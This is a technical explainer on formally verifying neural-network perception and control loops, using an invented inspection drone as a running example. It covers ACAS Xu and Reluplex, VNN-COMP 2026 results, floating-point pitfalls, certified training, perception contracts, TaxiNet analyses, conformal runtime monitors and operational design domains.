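Verifying a network is often much easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled perhaps 10 to 20 in a single hidden layer. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and defers the ReLUs. It can ignore many of them altogether.

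The networks receive five numbers about the two aircraft, including their speeds and courses, and choose among five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Because every input has a physical meaning, engineers could write down what the networks should do. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. These proofs are much more valuable than a proof about inputs close to a single example, because they cover whole ranges of encounters, including ones nobody has recorded.

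The standard test set now contains 186 questions about the prototype ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 s per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks didn't do everything their designers wanted.

A camera image provides no such inputs. Even a 52 by 52 pixel colour image, much smaller than a drone's camera would take, contains 8,112 numbers, and none of them is the distance to the pylon. Nobody can express "the pylon is closer than 10 m" as a range for each pixel. Researchers therefore prove local robustness instead, and each proof covers only small changes to one photograph.

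### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, and the organisers ran them all on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers fixed in training) to 138 million, and their tasks included classifying images, detecting malware, predicting wear in aircraft parts and controlling power grids. Whoever proposed a set chose its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per question for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network.

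The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
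| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions, or 94%. However, nearly a third of the questions came from the sentence classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that set, its share drops to 91%. Neither percentage is a good guide to perception in general, because the proposers also removed overly easy questions from several image sets.

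A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions only one pixel can change. The vision transformers are tiny, deliberately designed to be shallow and narrow, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. They also classified only 60% of ordinary test images correctly, too few for use on a drone. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, even though some questions allowed each pixel to change by only one step of brightness.

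Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but anyone who relies on its proofs is trusting a large amount of AI-written code. Other tools have made mistakes, so this calls for caution.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Tools lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, and its developer attributes some of its trouble to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The other seven gave 180 between them, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. These totals also include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply it.

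The real number may be higher. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a "violated" result only if the tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false "holds" can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That set's creators had already removed nearly all the questions for which an automated attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so I would be slow to rely on those 200 proofs, though it may have a much better method for transformers.

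Test sets with known answers are a better check. One contains counterexamples placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Of its 60 questions, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one wrongly, while NeuralSAT answered eight wrongly. A stronger remedy would be for each verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

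### Real numbers and floating-point code

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about a formula over real numbers, not about the network as the drone's computer runs it. The computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the format has no number between $10^8$ and $10^8 + 8$, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network and image.

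*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how an attacker can use floating-point error to construct images that defeat a network despite a verifier's guarantee. It also shows that someone who can alter the network's design or parameters can make a verifier based on linear bounds give wrong results. This second attack is a serious risk for a team that downloads a trained network from a stranger. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the full-precision network is the wrong thing to verify because it isn't the one in use.

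Rounding has also made the competition harder to score. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. In 2026 they recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 now earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, though the organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the network is run.

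The simplest protection against floating-point rounding error is to prove the property with a margin larger than the worst possible error. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, include rounding in their bounds. Engineers can also use a quantised network, which avoids floating-point rounding by calculating with whole numbers.

### Computing time and certified training

Many proofs would take too long even if every verifier were correct and rounding did no harm. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies, Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large and complex models among the persistent gaps, along with a shortage of real-world validation.

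The best reply is to train networks that are easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts a network to give the right answer on each example. *Certified training* also calculates bounds on the output for all the inputs around the example, and adjusts the network to make the worst case within those bounds acceptable. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 s for each of 10,000 test images:

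| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Right on the original image | Proved right for all allowed changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Going from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. If a drone misidentifies four objects in ten, proofs about the other six do not make it safer. The undecided cases also make it impossible to tell whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network appears less robust, but its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, while the standard network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%.

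Faster verifiers also help, as progress on ACAS Xu shows. For networks that verifiers still cannot handle, some tools offer a statistical guarantee instead, which allows a small probability of error.

### Pixel noise, fog and glare

More computing power wouldn't help if the proof covered the wrong images. A change of 2/255 per pixel is a reasonable model of slight sensor noise, or of an attacker who can make tiny changes to the image data. Fog changes nearly every pixel by much more than that, and low sun can turn part of an image white.

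Increasing $\varepsilon$ until the set includes fog doesn't work. If every pixel may change by half the full range of brightness, the set around any photograph includes the same plain grey image. A network can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust around both a photograph of a pylon and a photograph of an empty field. Even at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the set contains images in which the pylon has disappeared, so "pylon" is no longer the right label.

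*Semantic perturbations* describe the change itself with a few numbers. A crude model of fog mixes the photograph with a uniform fog colour $c$:

$$x(\theta) = (1-\theta)\,x_0 + \theta c, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 0.3$$

The verifier now has to cover one number, $\theta$, instead of thousands of independent pixels. The model is still wrong in an important way, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

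The competition includes a set of this kind for camera movement, based on detailed 3D scans of rooms. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 questions and proved 93 properties. But the movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which the inspection drone at full speed covers in less than a microsecond. The set also simplifies the problem by letting each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement, which adds many images that no camera could take.

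When nobody has an equation for a change, engineers can instead use a *generative model*, a second network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic image. They connect it to the perception network and verify the pair as one network with only a few inputs. One competition set uses this method for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The method restores much of what made ACAS Xu tractable, since two of the inputs again have a physical meaning. Nine tools solved all 60 questions in the set.

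The proof is limited to images that the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to draw glare on wet steel, the proof does not cover that condition, and no verifier can detect the omission. Engineers have to compare the generated images with real ones from the site. A change of place can reduce accuracy substantially. One of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test used only sign types that both countries share.

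### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu engineers could define a dangerous encounter in terms of positions and speeds. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Local robustness avoids the problem by taking a person's label for the original photograph as the right answer and requiring the network to give that answer for all nearby images. This is a test of consistency, which a useless network can pass. For example, a network that labels every image "pylon" is robust around every photograph of a pylon. If $Y$ comes from the network's own answer instead of a person's label, the proof can succeed even when the network gives the same wrong answer for the original photograph and all nearby images.

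One response is to specify a weaker property that doesn't require defining the object. Verifiers in the competition had to determine whether at least one box from a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. However, a detector could satisfy this property while also reporting other objects that aren't there.

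Another solution is to use generated images, because whoever requests an image already knows what it is supposed to show. In the competition's road images, one input to the generator sets the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the property requires a second network's estimate to stay close to that distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. However, a counterexample doesn't show whether the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it.

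The drone's engineers may not need a definition of "pylon" to protect the site's boundary. The controller needs a position, and surveyors can measure the true position independently, so the engineers can write the camera's perception contract as a limit on position error. They can then prove properties of the whole control loop by assuming the network meets that limit, but they have to use measurement and statistical testing to check whether it does in fog.

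## Can the whole control loop be verified when perception is learned?

Camera images and large networks are so hard to verify directly that researchers who want to prove something about a whole control loop replace both with a simpler description of how the estimated state can differ from the true one. They then verify the loop using this description, with the controller and the vehicle's motion modeled as before. For the inspection drone, a single statement that the estimated position is never more than 5 m from the true one might replace the lens, the weather and all the trained parameters.

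The description can be a worst-case bound, which lists the estimates possible in each true state, and the proof must hold for all of them. It can also be a *probabilistic abstraction*, which gives every estimate a probability, so the result is a probability of failure instead of a yes or no.

### Perception contracts

A worst-case bound of this kind is a perception contract. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write it as a relation $M(s, \hat{s})$ between the true state $s$ and the estimate $\hat{s}$. The simplest contract is a fixed limit on the error, $|s - \hat{s}| \le r$.

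Engineers then compare the network's estimates with known true positions to check that the contract fits, which the survey calls conformance. This check relies on samples, so it does not prove that the contract always holds. Engineers also prove that the loop stays safe for every estimate the contract allows, which the survey calls correctness.

A fixed limit on perception error makes the monitor switch to the fallback controller farther from the boundary than necessary when the error varies with distance. Suppose the drone's camera misjudges the distance to the boundary by at most a tenth of the true distance, on a site where that distance can reach 100 m. A fixed limit would have to be 10 m, so the monitor would switch at an estimated 38.5 m, which is the 28.5 m stopping distance plus 10 m. If the contract instead limits the error to a tenth of the true distance, the monitor can switch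 at an estimated 31.35 m, because a drone that is really 28.5 m away can't produce a larger estimate.

Software can search for contracts like this. In some of the work that Mitra and colleagues survey, the search considers only contracts under which the loop is provably safe and picks the one that best fits the recorded data. The proof succeeds by construction, and any weakness in the network shows up as recorded estimates that fall outside the contract. Researchers have used perception contracts for lane keeping, formation flight and automated landing. In one landing study, they started with a wide range of light levels and sun angles and narrowed it until they found a contract that fitted the data and kept the aircraft safe.

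The drone can't check such a contract in flight, since doing so would require the true position.

### An aircraft steered along a taxiway

The best-studied example of a probabilistic abstraction is TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A controller uses the two estimates to steer straight, left or right.

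Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, had 11,108 images with known positions and headings. They divided position into five bands and heading into three, and counted how often the network reported each band. For heading, the counts give these rates:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
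| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace the camera and the network. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, they form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the current state fixes the probability of each next state. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway, by straying more than 8 m from the centre line, or turns more than 35° away from that line.

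The published rates are enough to follow the first two decisions by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, so it should go straight. The network reports "centred" with probability 0.842 and "pointing left" with probability 0.304, and the controller responds to that pair by turning right:

$$0.842 \times 0.304 = 0.256$$

Rarer combinations of estimates bring the probability of a right turn to 0.266. After that turn, the aircraft is right of centre and points right. If the network then outputs "centred" (probability 0.339) and "pointing left" (0.107), the controller turns right again and the heading error passes 35°. Rarer combinations bring the probability of this second turn to 0.037. The probability that the heading error passes 35° within two decisions is therefore about $0.266 \times 0.037$, or 1%.

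That rate would be unacceptable at an airport, but it comes from a model, not from measurements of a real aircraft. In the model, a single turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways and a whole band in heading, and errors in the two estimates are independent. Real steering is finer and gives the controller more chances to correct a mistake.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime check. From the values of the network's internal neurons, they extracted rules that flag images on which the network is likely to be wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, the network got the heading band right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for all images, and the position band right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. Because an accident needs several errors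 in succession, these small gains reduce the result of the same two-decision calculation from 1% to 0.4%.

The model may also underestimate how often the system aborts. It assumes that each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of failing, so the probability of three failures in a row is only 0.6%. On a real taxiway, consecutive images can have the same glare, so one failure can make the next more likely.

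Only the step from error rates to failure probability is proved in this analysis, because PRISM's arithmetic is exact. The error rates are estimated from samples. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but the calculation became too slow beyond a horizon of four steps, and it left out any error that had never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 left-pointing images produced the answer "right", but the true rate of that error could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same.

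A worst-case analysis needs no error rates. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* assumes that the network can return any estimate, and uses software to work out which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the centre line and points more than 11.66° to the right, the network may report "right of centre, pointing right", "centred, pointing right" or "right of centre, pointing straight". The last two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, as the aircraft needs to.

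TaxiNet doesn't meet this requirement. At the rates measured in 2023, an aircraft one band right of centre and pointing right gets the left turn it needs only about 76% of the time. A worst-case proof no longer applies once the network breaks the contract, but the probabilistic analysis can still estimate how often the failures lead to an accident.

The worst-case result can also be used as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates becomes unacceptable. The monitor can work without receiving the true position because, in the model, the starting point and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. Wind or a slipping tyre would undermine that assumption.

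### Bright and dark taxiways

The 2023 analysis combined TaxiNet images taken in good and bad light. Christopher Watson and colleagues separated them in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight in the dark, the network wrongly classified it as pointing to one side in 621 images and classified it correctly in 499.

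The researchers built one Markov chain for each kind of light and joined them into sequences. Each stretch lasted 20 steps, and the aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
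| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and only slightly more than half the correct figure for a dark one. Pooling draws the lighting independently at every step, so the model doesn't account for long periods of darkness.

An operator rarely knows the order of conditions in advance. For that case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. Suppose some condition on the aircraft's state holds at the start of a stretch, that it holds again at the end of any stretch that avoids an error, and that no stretch has an error probability above $\varepsilon$. After $k$ stretches in any order, the probability of an error is at most

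$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. This bound is often loose. The hard part is finding a condition that still holds after every stretch while keeping $\varepsilon$ small.

The same method showed that a simulated racing car was more prone to error on left-hand bends than on right-hand ones. A small network estimated the car's position from laser distance readings. The error probability was 6.9% for four right-hand bends in a row and 33.8% for four left-hand bends, a difference that a single average over all tracks would have hidden.

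As with the earlier analysis, the calculations and the rule are proved, but the error rates are estimated from counts on images or simulated readings. Someone also has to think of each condition to model, because chains for "bright" and "dark" give no information about fog.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

A real safety argument will contain several kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them and records what each conclusion depends on. Users describe random scenes in the Scenic language, write contracts for the components, and support each contract with simulated tests, a formal proof or a stated assumption. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies every step of the proofs.

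The first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The argument has these parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller brakes fully when the estimated gap is too small | Proof |
| The median is accurate when the radar and laser are | Proof |
| The radar and laser are accurate in their rated conditions | Assumption, standing in for the manufacturers' guarantees |
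| The speed reading is accurate | Assumption |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumption, with at least 99% probability |
| The distance estimate is accurate in all other conditions | Simulated tests |

The rated conditions covered 35% of the scenes. The tool didn't need to simulate those, so it could spend all its time on the rest. After eight hours it had shown that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when testing the whole system without the proofs and sensor guarantees. Both figures have 99.8% confidence, meaning the procedure gives a correct lower bound at least 99.8% of the time.

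The second case study is closer to the inspection drone. A simulated quadcopter flies along a wall in wind, using satellite navigation and a camera-based estimate of its movement. The rated conditions covered 53% of the scenes. The bound after eight hours was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. This halves the permitted failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%, largely because the same testing time has to cover only about half the scenes.

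Neither study contains a perception network. The car's "camera" returns the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's two sensors return the true position plus errors. The tool accepts black-box components, so it could test a real network, but these results don't show how good the bound would be. The bounds apply only to the simulator and the mixture of scenes the user specified. If the manufacturers' guarantees are wrong, the improvement over plain testing has no basis.

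### Conformal prediction

Error rates and simulated tests describe what happens on average, but a monitor in flight needs a limit on how wrong the current estimate might be. *Conformal prediction* provides one without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the drone's engineers make 99 calibration flights with a surveyor's instrument tracking the true position, and record the camera's largest position error in each flight. They want a limit that holds with 90% probability. The recipe is to sort the $n$ errors and take the one in position

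$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of failure and the brackets mean "round up". With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th smallest error, say 3.2 m. The largest error in the next flight will be at most 3.2 m with a probability of at least 90%.

If nothing distinguishes the new flight from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however large or opaque the network is. Stronger guarantees need more data, and a limit that holds with 99.9% probability needs at least 999 calibration flights.

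The condition that nothing distinguishes the new flight from the old ones is called *exchangeability*. It means that the flights could be put in any order without changing the probability of the data. Successive images from one flight usually don't meet this condition because they share the same light and background, so the engineers should calibrate on whole flights.

A change of weather breaks exchangeability. Suppose 80% of the calibration flights were in clear air and 20% in fog, and the 3.2 m limit holds on every clear flight but on only half the foggy ones. Overall, it holds $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$ of the time, as guaranteed, but on a foggy day it holds only half the time. If the calibration flights included no fog, the guarantee doesn't cover a foggy day at all.

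An adversary more thoroughly breaks the assumption that new flights are like the calibration flights. Someone who wants the drone to cross its boundary looks for the reflection or painted pattern that produces the largest error, rather than picking a scene at random, and can keep trying until one works. Collecting more calibration flights doesn't help, because the attacked flight still isn't like them.

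Statisticians have extended the method to tolerate a limited shift between calibration and use, but engineers must then choose in advance how large a shift to allow for.

### Monitors that work from images

In 2026, two research teams published monitors that use conformal prediction to check temporal requirements from camera images. The monitors differ in what the network estimates.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, wanted a monitor that operators could reuse when the requirements change. Their network estimates robustness values for a fixed set of simple requirements, such as "the space ahead stayed clear for the last four steps", and the monitor combines these using minimums and maximums to evaluate larger formulas. Neither operation enlarges an error, so error limits on the basic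 values also apply to every formula built from them, and the network doesn't need retraining. They also built a "rolling" version, in which the network estimates only the current values and the monitor works out the history.

They tested both the rolling version and the reusable basis on a simulated crossing, where a robot passes three pedestrians, and on driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The driving was real, but the images were small overhead pictures drawn from the recorded positions, which are much easier to interpret than views from a car's camera. The baseline was an older method that bounds each value at each moment separately, then widens the limits so that they all hold at once. At the crossing, every moment was safe under a requirement that looked back 16 steps. The baseline certified 36% of those moments as safe, the rolling version 60% and the reusable basis 87%.

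The driving scenes include moments that were not safe, so they show the price of certifying more. For one safety-critical quantity, 96% of moments were truly safe:

| Monitor | Moments certified safe | Unsafe moments wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Rolling | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Reusable basis | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Rolling, calibrated on whole episodes | 46.1% | 0% |
| Reusable basis, calibrated on whole episodes | 52.0% | 0% |

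The monitor in the third row met its guarantee but still certified nearly a third of the unsafe moments as safe. Its limits only have to hold at 90% of randomly chosen moments, and just 4% of the moments were unsafe, so it could have certified all of them and still met the guarantee. Calibrating on the worst error in each episode removed the false certificates in this test, but the monitor then certified far less. For another quantity, where 62% of moments were safe, the two stricter monitors certified only 3% and 4%. To judge a monitor with a "90% guarantee", a reader therefore also needs its error rate on unsafe moments alone.

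*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines conditions by similarity to reference images instead of by physical quantities. A pretrained vision network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be close to the lists for similar scenes. The user supplies the reference images, for instance of a gripper holding a block. The condition "holding the block" is true when the current embedding is close enough to that of one of the references, and the usual temporal operators combine these conditions. This suits requirements that are easier to show than to measure, but distance in the embedding has no units and can be hard to explain to an inspector.

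Conformal prediction can set the distance that counts as close enough. In a simple navigation task, a monitor with a threshold tuned for overall accuracy detected 83% of arrivals at the goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. With a conformal threshold, it detected 93% of arrivals, but the share of its detections that were correct fell to 79%.

The team scored the harder tasks with the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect monitor:

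| Task | Embedding temporal logic | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulated robot-arm tasks, average | 0.817 | 0.790 and 0.751 |
| Sorting blocks, the hardest of the three | 0.593 | 0.585 for the better baseline |
| Recordings of real robot arms | 0.813 | 0.390 |

In simulation, the monitor only slightly outperforms the baselines, which detect images that look unlike those from successful runs. One baseline beat it on a pick-and-place task, 0.992 to 0.961. The monitor's lead is much larger on real recordings, but that result comes from five episodes, and the baseline was a small general-purpose vision-language model with two billion parameters. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five episodes. The headline simulation results use the accuracy-tuned threshold, so they have no conformal guarantee.

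### Can a guarantee reach the physical world?

All of these guarantees depend on a description of the world, and researchers disagree about how far they can go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The scheme needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The drone's boundary proof has the same structure, which the proposal extends to systems whose effects are far harder to model. Sanjit Seshia, who worked on both ScenicProver and the survey of perception contracts, is a co-author of the proposal.

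Andrew Dickson objected later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world, over a short time. Many of the most feared threats involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubted that AI would improve the modelling soon enough to matter.

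The proposal's defenders can accept the point about symbols, because the guarantee in the 2024 paper holds only relative to the world model and can be a bound on the probability of harm. Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Engineers also routinely rely on conditional guarantees. For example, a bridge designer calculates with a model of steel, and somebody tests whether the steel matches it.

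The disagreement is therefore about how good the world model can be, which depends on the task. To keep the drone inside its boundary, engineers need a position, a speed, a reaction time and a braking limit, and they can measure all four. Nobody has a comparable list for deciding whether a new organism is dangerous. Dickson's argument is strong for the organism and much weaker for the drone, although even the drone's position depends on perception that engineers can only test by sampling.

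Since then, proofs have become much faster to write, but there has been less progress on making simulations match reality. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for their braking system by hand. For the drone, which was about as complex, the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them, so nobody had to trust the assistant. Faster proofs don't make the simulated wind more like real wind, and the team leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

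## How is an operational envelope defined and monitored?

If a drone's perception guarantee was calibrated on clear days, it doesn't cover flights in fog. The drone's operational envelope therefore has to state the conditions in which the evidence about the drone holds, and the drone has to detect when it is outside them.

### Attributes and permitted ranges

An envelope starts as a list of attributes, such as wind speed or road type, with the permitted values of each. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts these attributes into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, which include weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. A car maker might permit motorways, rain below a stated rate and speeds up to 100 km/h, and exclude everything else.

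*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adapts this structure to aircraft, replacing roads with landing pads, geofences, trees and buildings, and traffic with other drones. One of its envelopes is for a drone whose neural network detects people on a landing pad. It permits heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll of up to 10° either way, because the team recorded the network's training images in those conditions and people would look too small from higher up.

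The team's software turns the envelope into an RTLola monitor, but someone must still match each attribute to a logged signal by hand. For example, the envelope gave height above the ground, while the flight computer logged height above sea level, in millimetres. The limits of 20 and 50 m became 200 and 230 m in the generated monitor, which is correct only where the ground is 180 m above sea level.

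Many envelopes are less exact than this one. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, complained that existing work didn't express envelopes directly in numbers. ASAM OpenODD, a machine-readable format for describing the envelopes of road vehicles, reached version 1.0 in 2025.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes the operational domain of a whole aircraft from the operational design domain of a machine-learning component inside it. For example, an aircraft may be fit to fly at night even though the component was trained only on daylight images. Torens and colleagues would rather have software than the pilot keep track of this difference, because pilots already have enough to do.

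An envelope can also record what a system is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy.

### When conditions interact

Defining a separate range for each condition is misleading when the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose the inspection drone's camera works in low sun over dry steel and in high sun over wet steel. The engineers might then list both low sun and wet steel as permitted. That list would also permit low sun over wet steel, a combination that nobody has tested and that can reflect sunlight straight into the lens.

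In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) found such a weakness in TaxiNet, the taxiing network. It performed badly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, apparently because of the aircraft's own shadow. Under heavy cloud there was no shadow, and most of the problem disappeared. A limit on the hour alone would needlessly exclude cloudy afternoons, and a limit on cloud cover alone would needlessly exclude clear mornings.

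In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of ranges the *taxonomy* and the relationships between attributes the *ontology*. They consider many of these relationships almost impossible to define beforehand, especially those involving weather.

An operational envelope can also allow different levels of service in different conditions. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines an envelope as a set of pairs, each consisting of a level of service and a context in which the system can provide it. Such an envelope can include conditions in which the system may continue operating but must do less.

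### The drone's 36 combinations

The invented drone's envelope has four attributes:

- Wind is calm (below 4 m/s), moderate (4 to 8 m/s) or strong (8 to 12 m/s). Above 12 m/s, the drone doesn't fly.
- Light is good or poor. Poor light includes dusk and low sun shining into the camera.
- Satellite navigation is valid, degraded or invalid.
- The radio link is working or lost.

That makes $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ combinations. In the table, N means normal operation and O means outside the envelope. R means reduced function, in which the drone flies at no more than 5 m/s and doesn't start on a new structure.

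| Satellite navigation, radio | Calm, good light | Calm, poor light | Moderate, good light | Moderate, poor light | Strong, good light | Strong, poor light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, working | N | R | N | R | R | O |
| Valid, lost | R | R | R | R | R | O |
| Degraded, working | R | O | R | O | O | O |
| Degraded, lost | R | O | R | O | O | O |
| Invalid, working | R | O | R | O | O | O |
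| Invalid, lost | O | O | O | O | O | O |

The drone always needs a good position estimate, either from satellites or from its camera, and the camera needs good light. In strong wind the drone needs both sources, because it would drift quickly if it relied on one and that one failed. Without satellite navigation, it also needs an operator who can take over.

Of the 36 combinations, two are normal, 14 allow reduced function and 20 are outside the envelope. Every value of every attribute appears in at least one of the 16 permitted combinations, so if the engineers had written four separate lists of permitted values, they would have approved all 36. Shortening the lists enough to exclude all 20 would leave at most 8 of the 16 permitted combinations.

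Adding "wet or dry" would double the table to 72 combinations. Torfah and colleagues describe a fairly coarse division of TaxiNet's conditions, by hour, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks, that has 6,144 combinations. *Tree Based Scenario Classification* describes how software can list the possible combinations and find those that no recorded drive contains. But nobody can judge thousands of combinations one at a time, which is a good reason to try deriving the envelope from data.

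### An envelope derived from data

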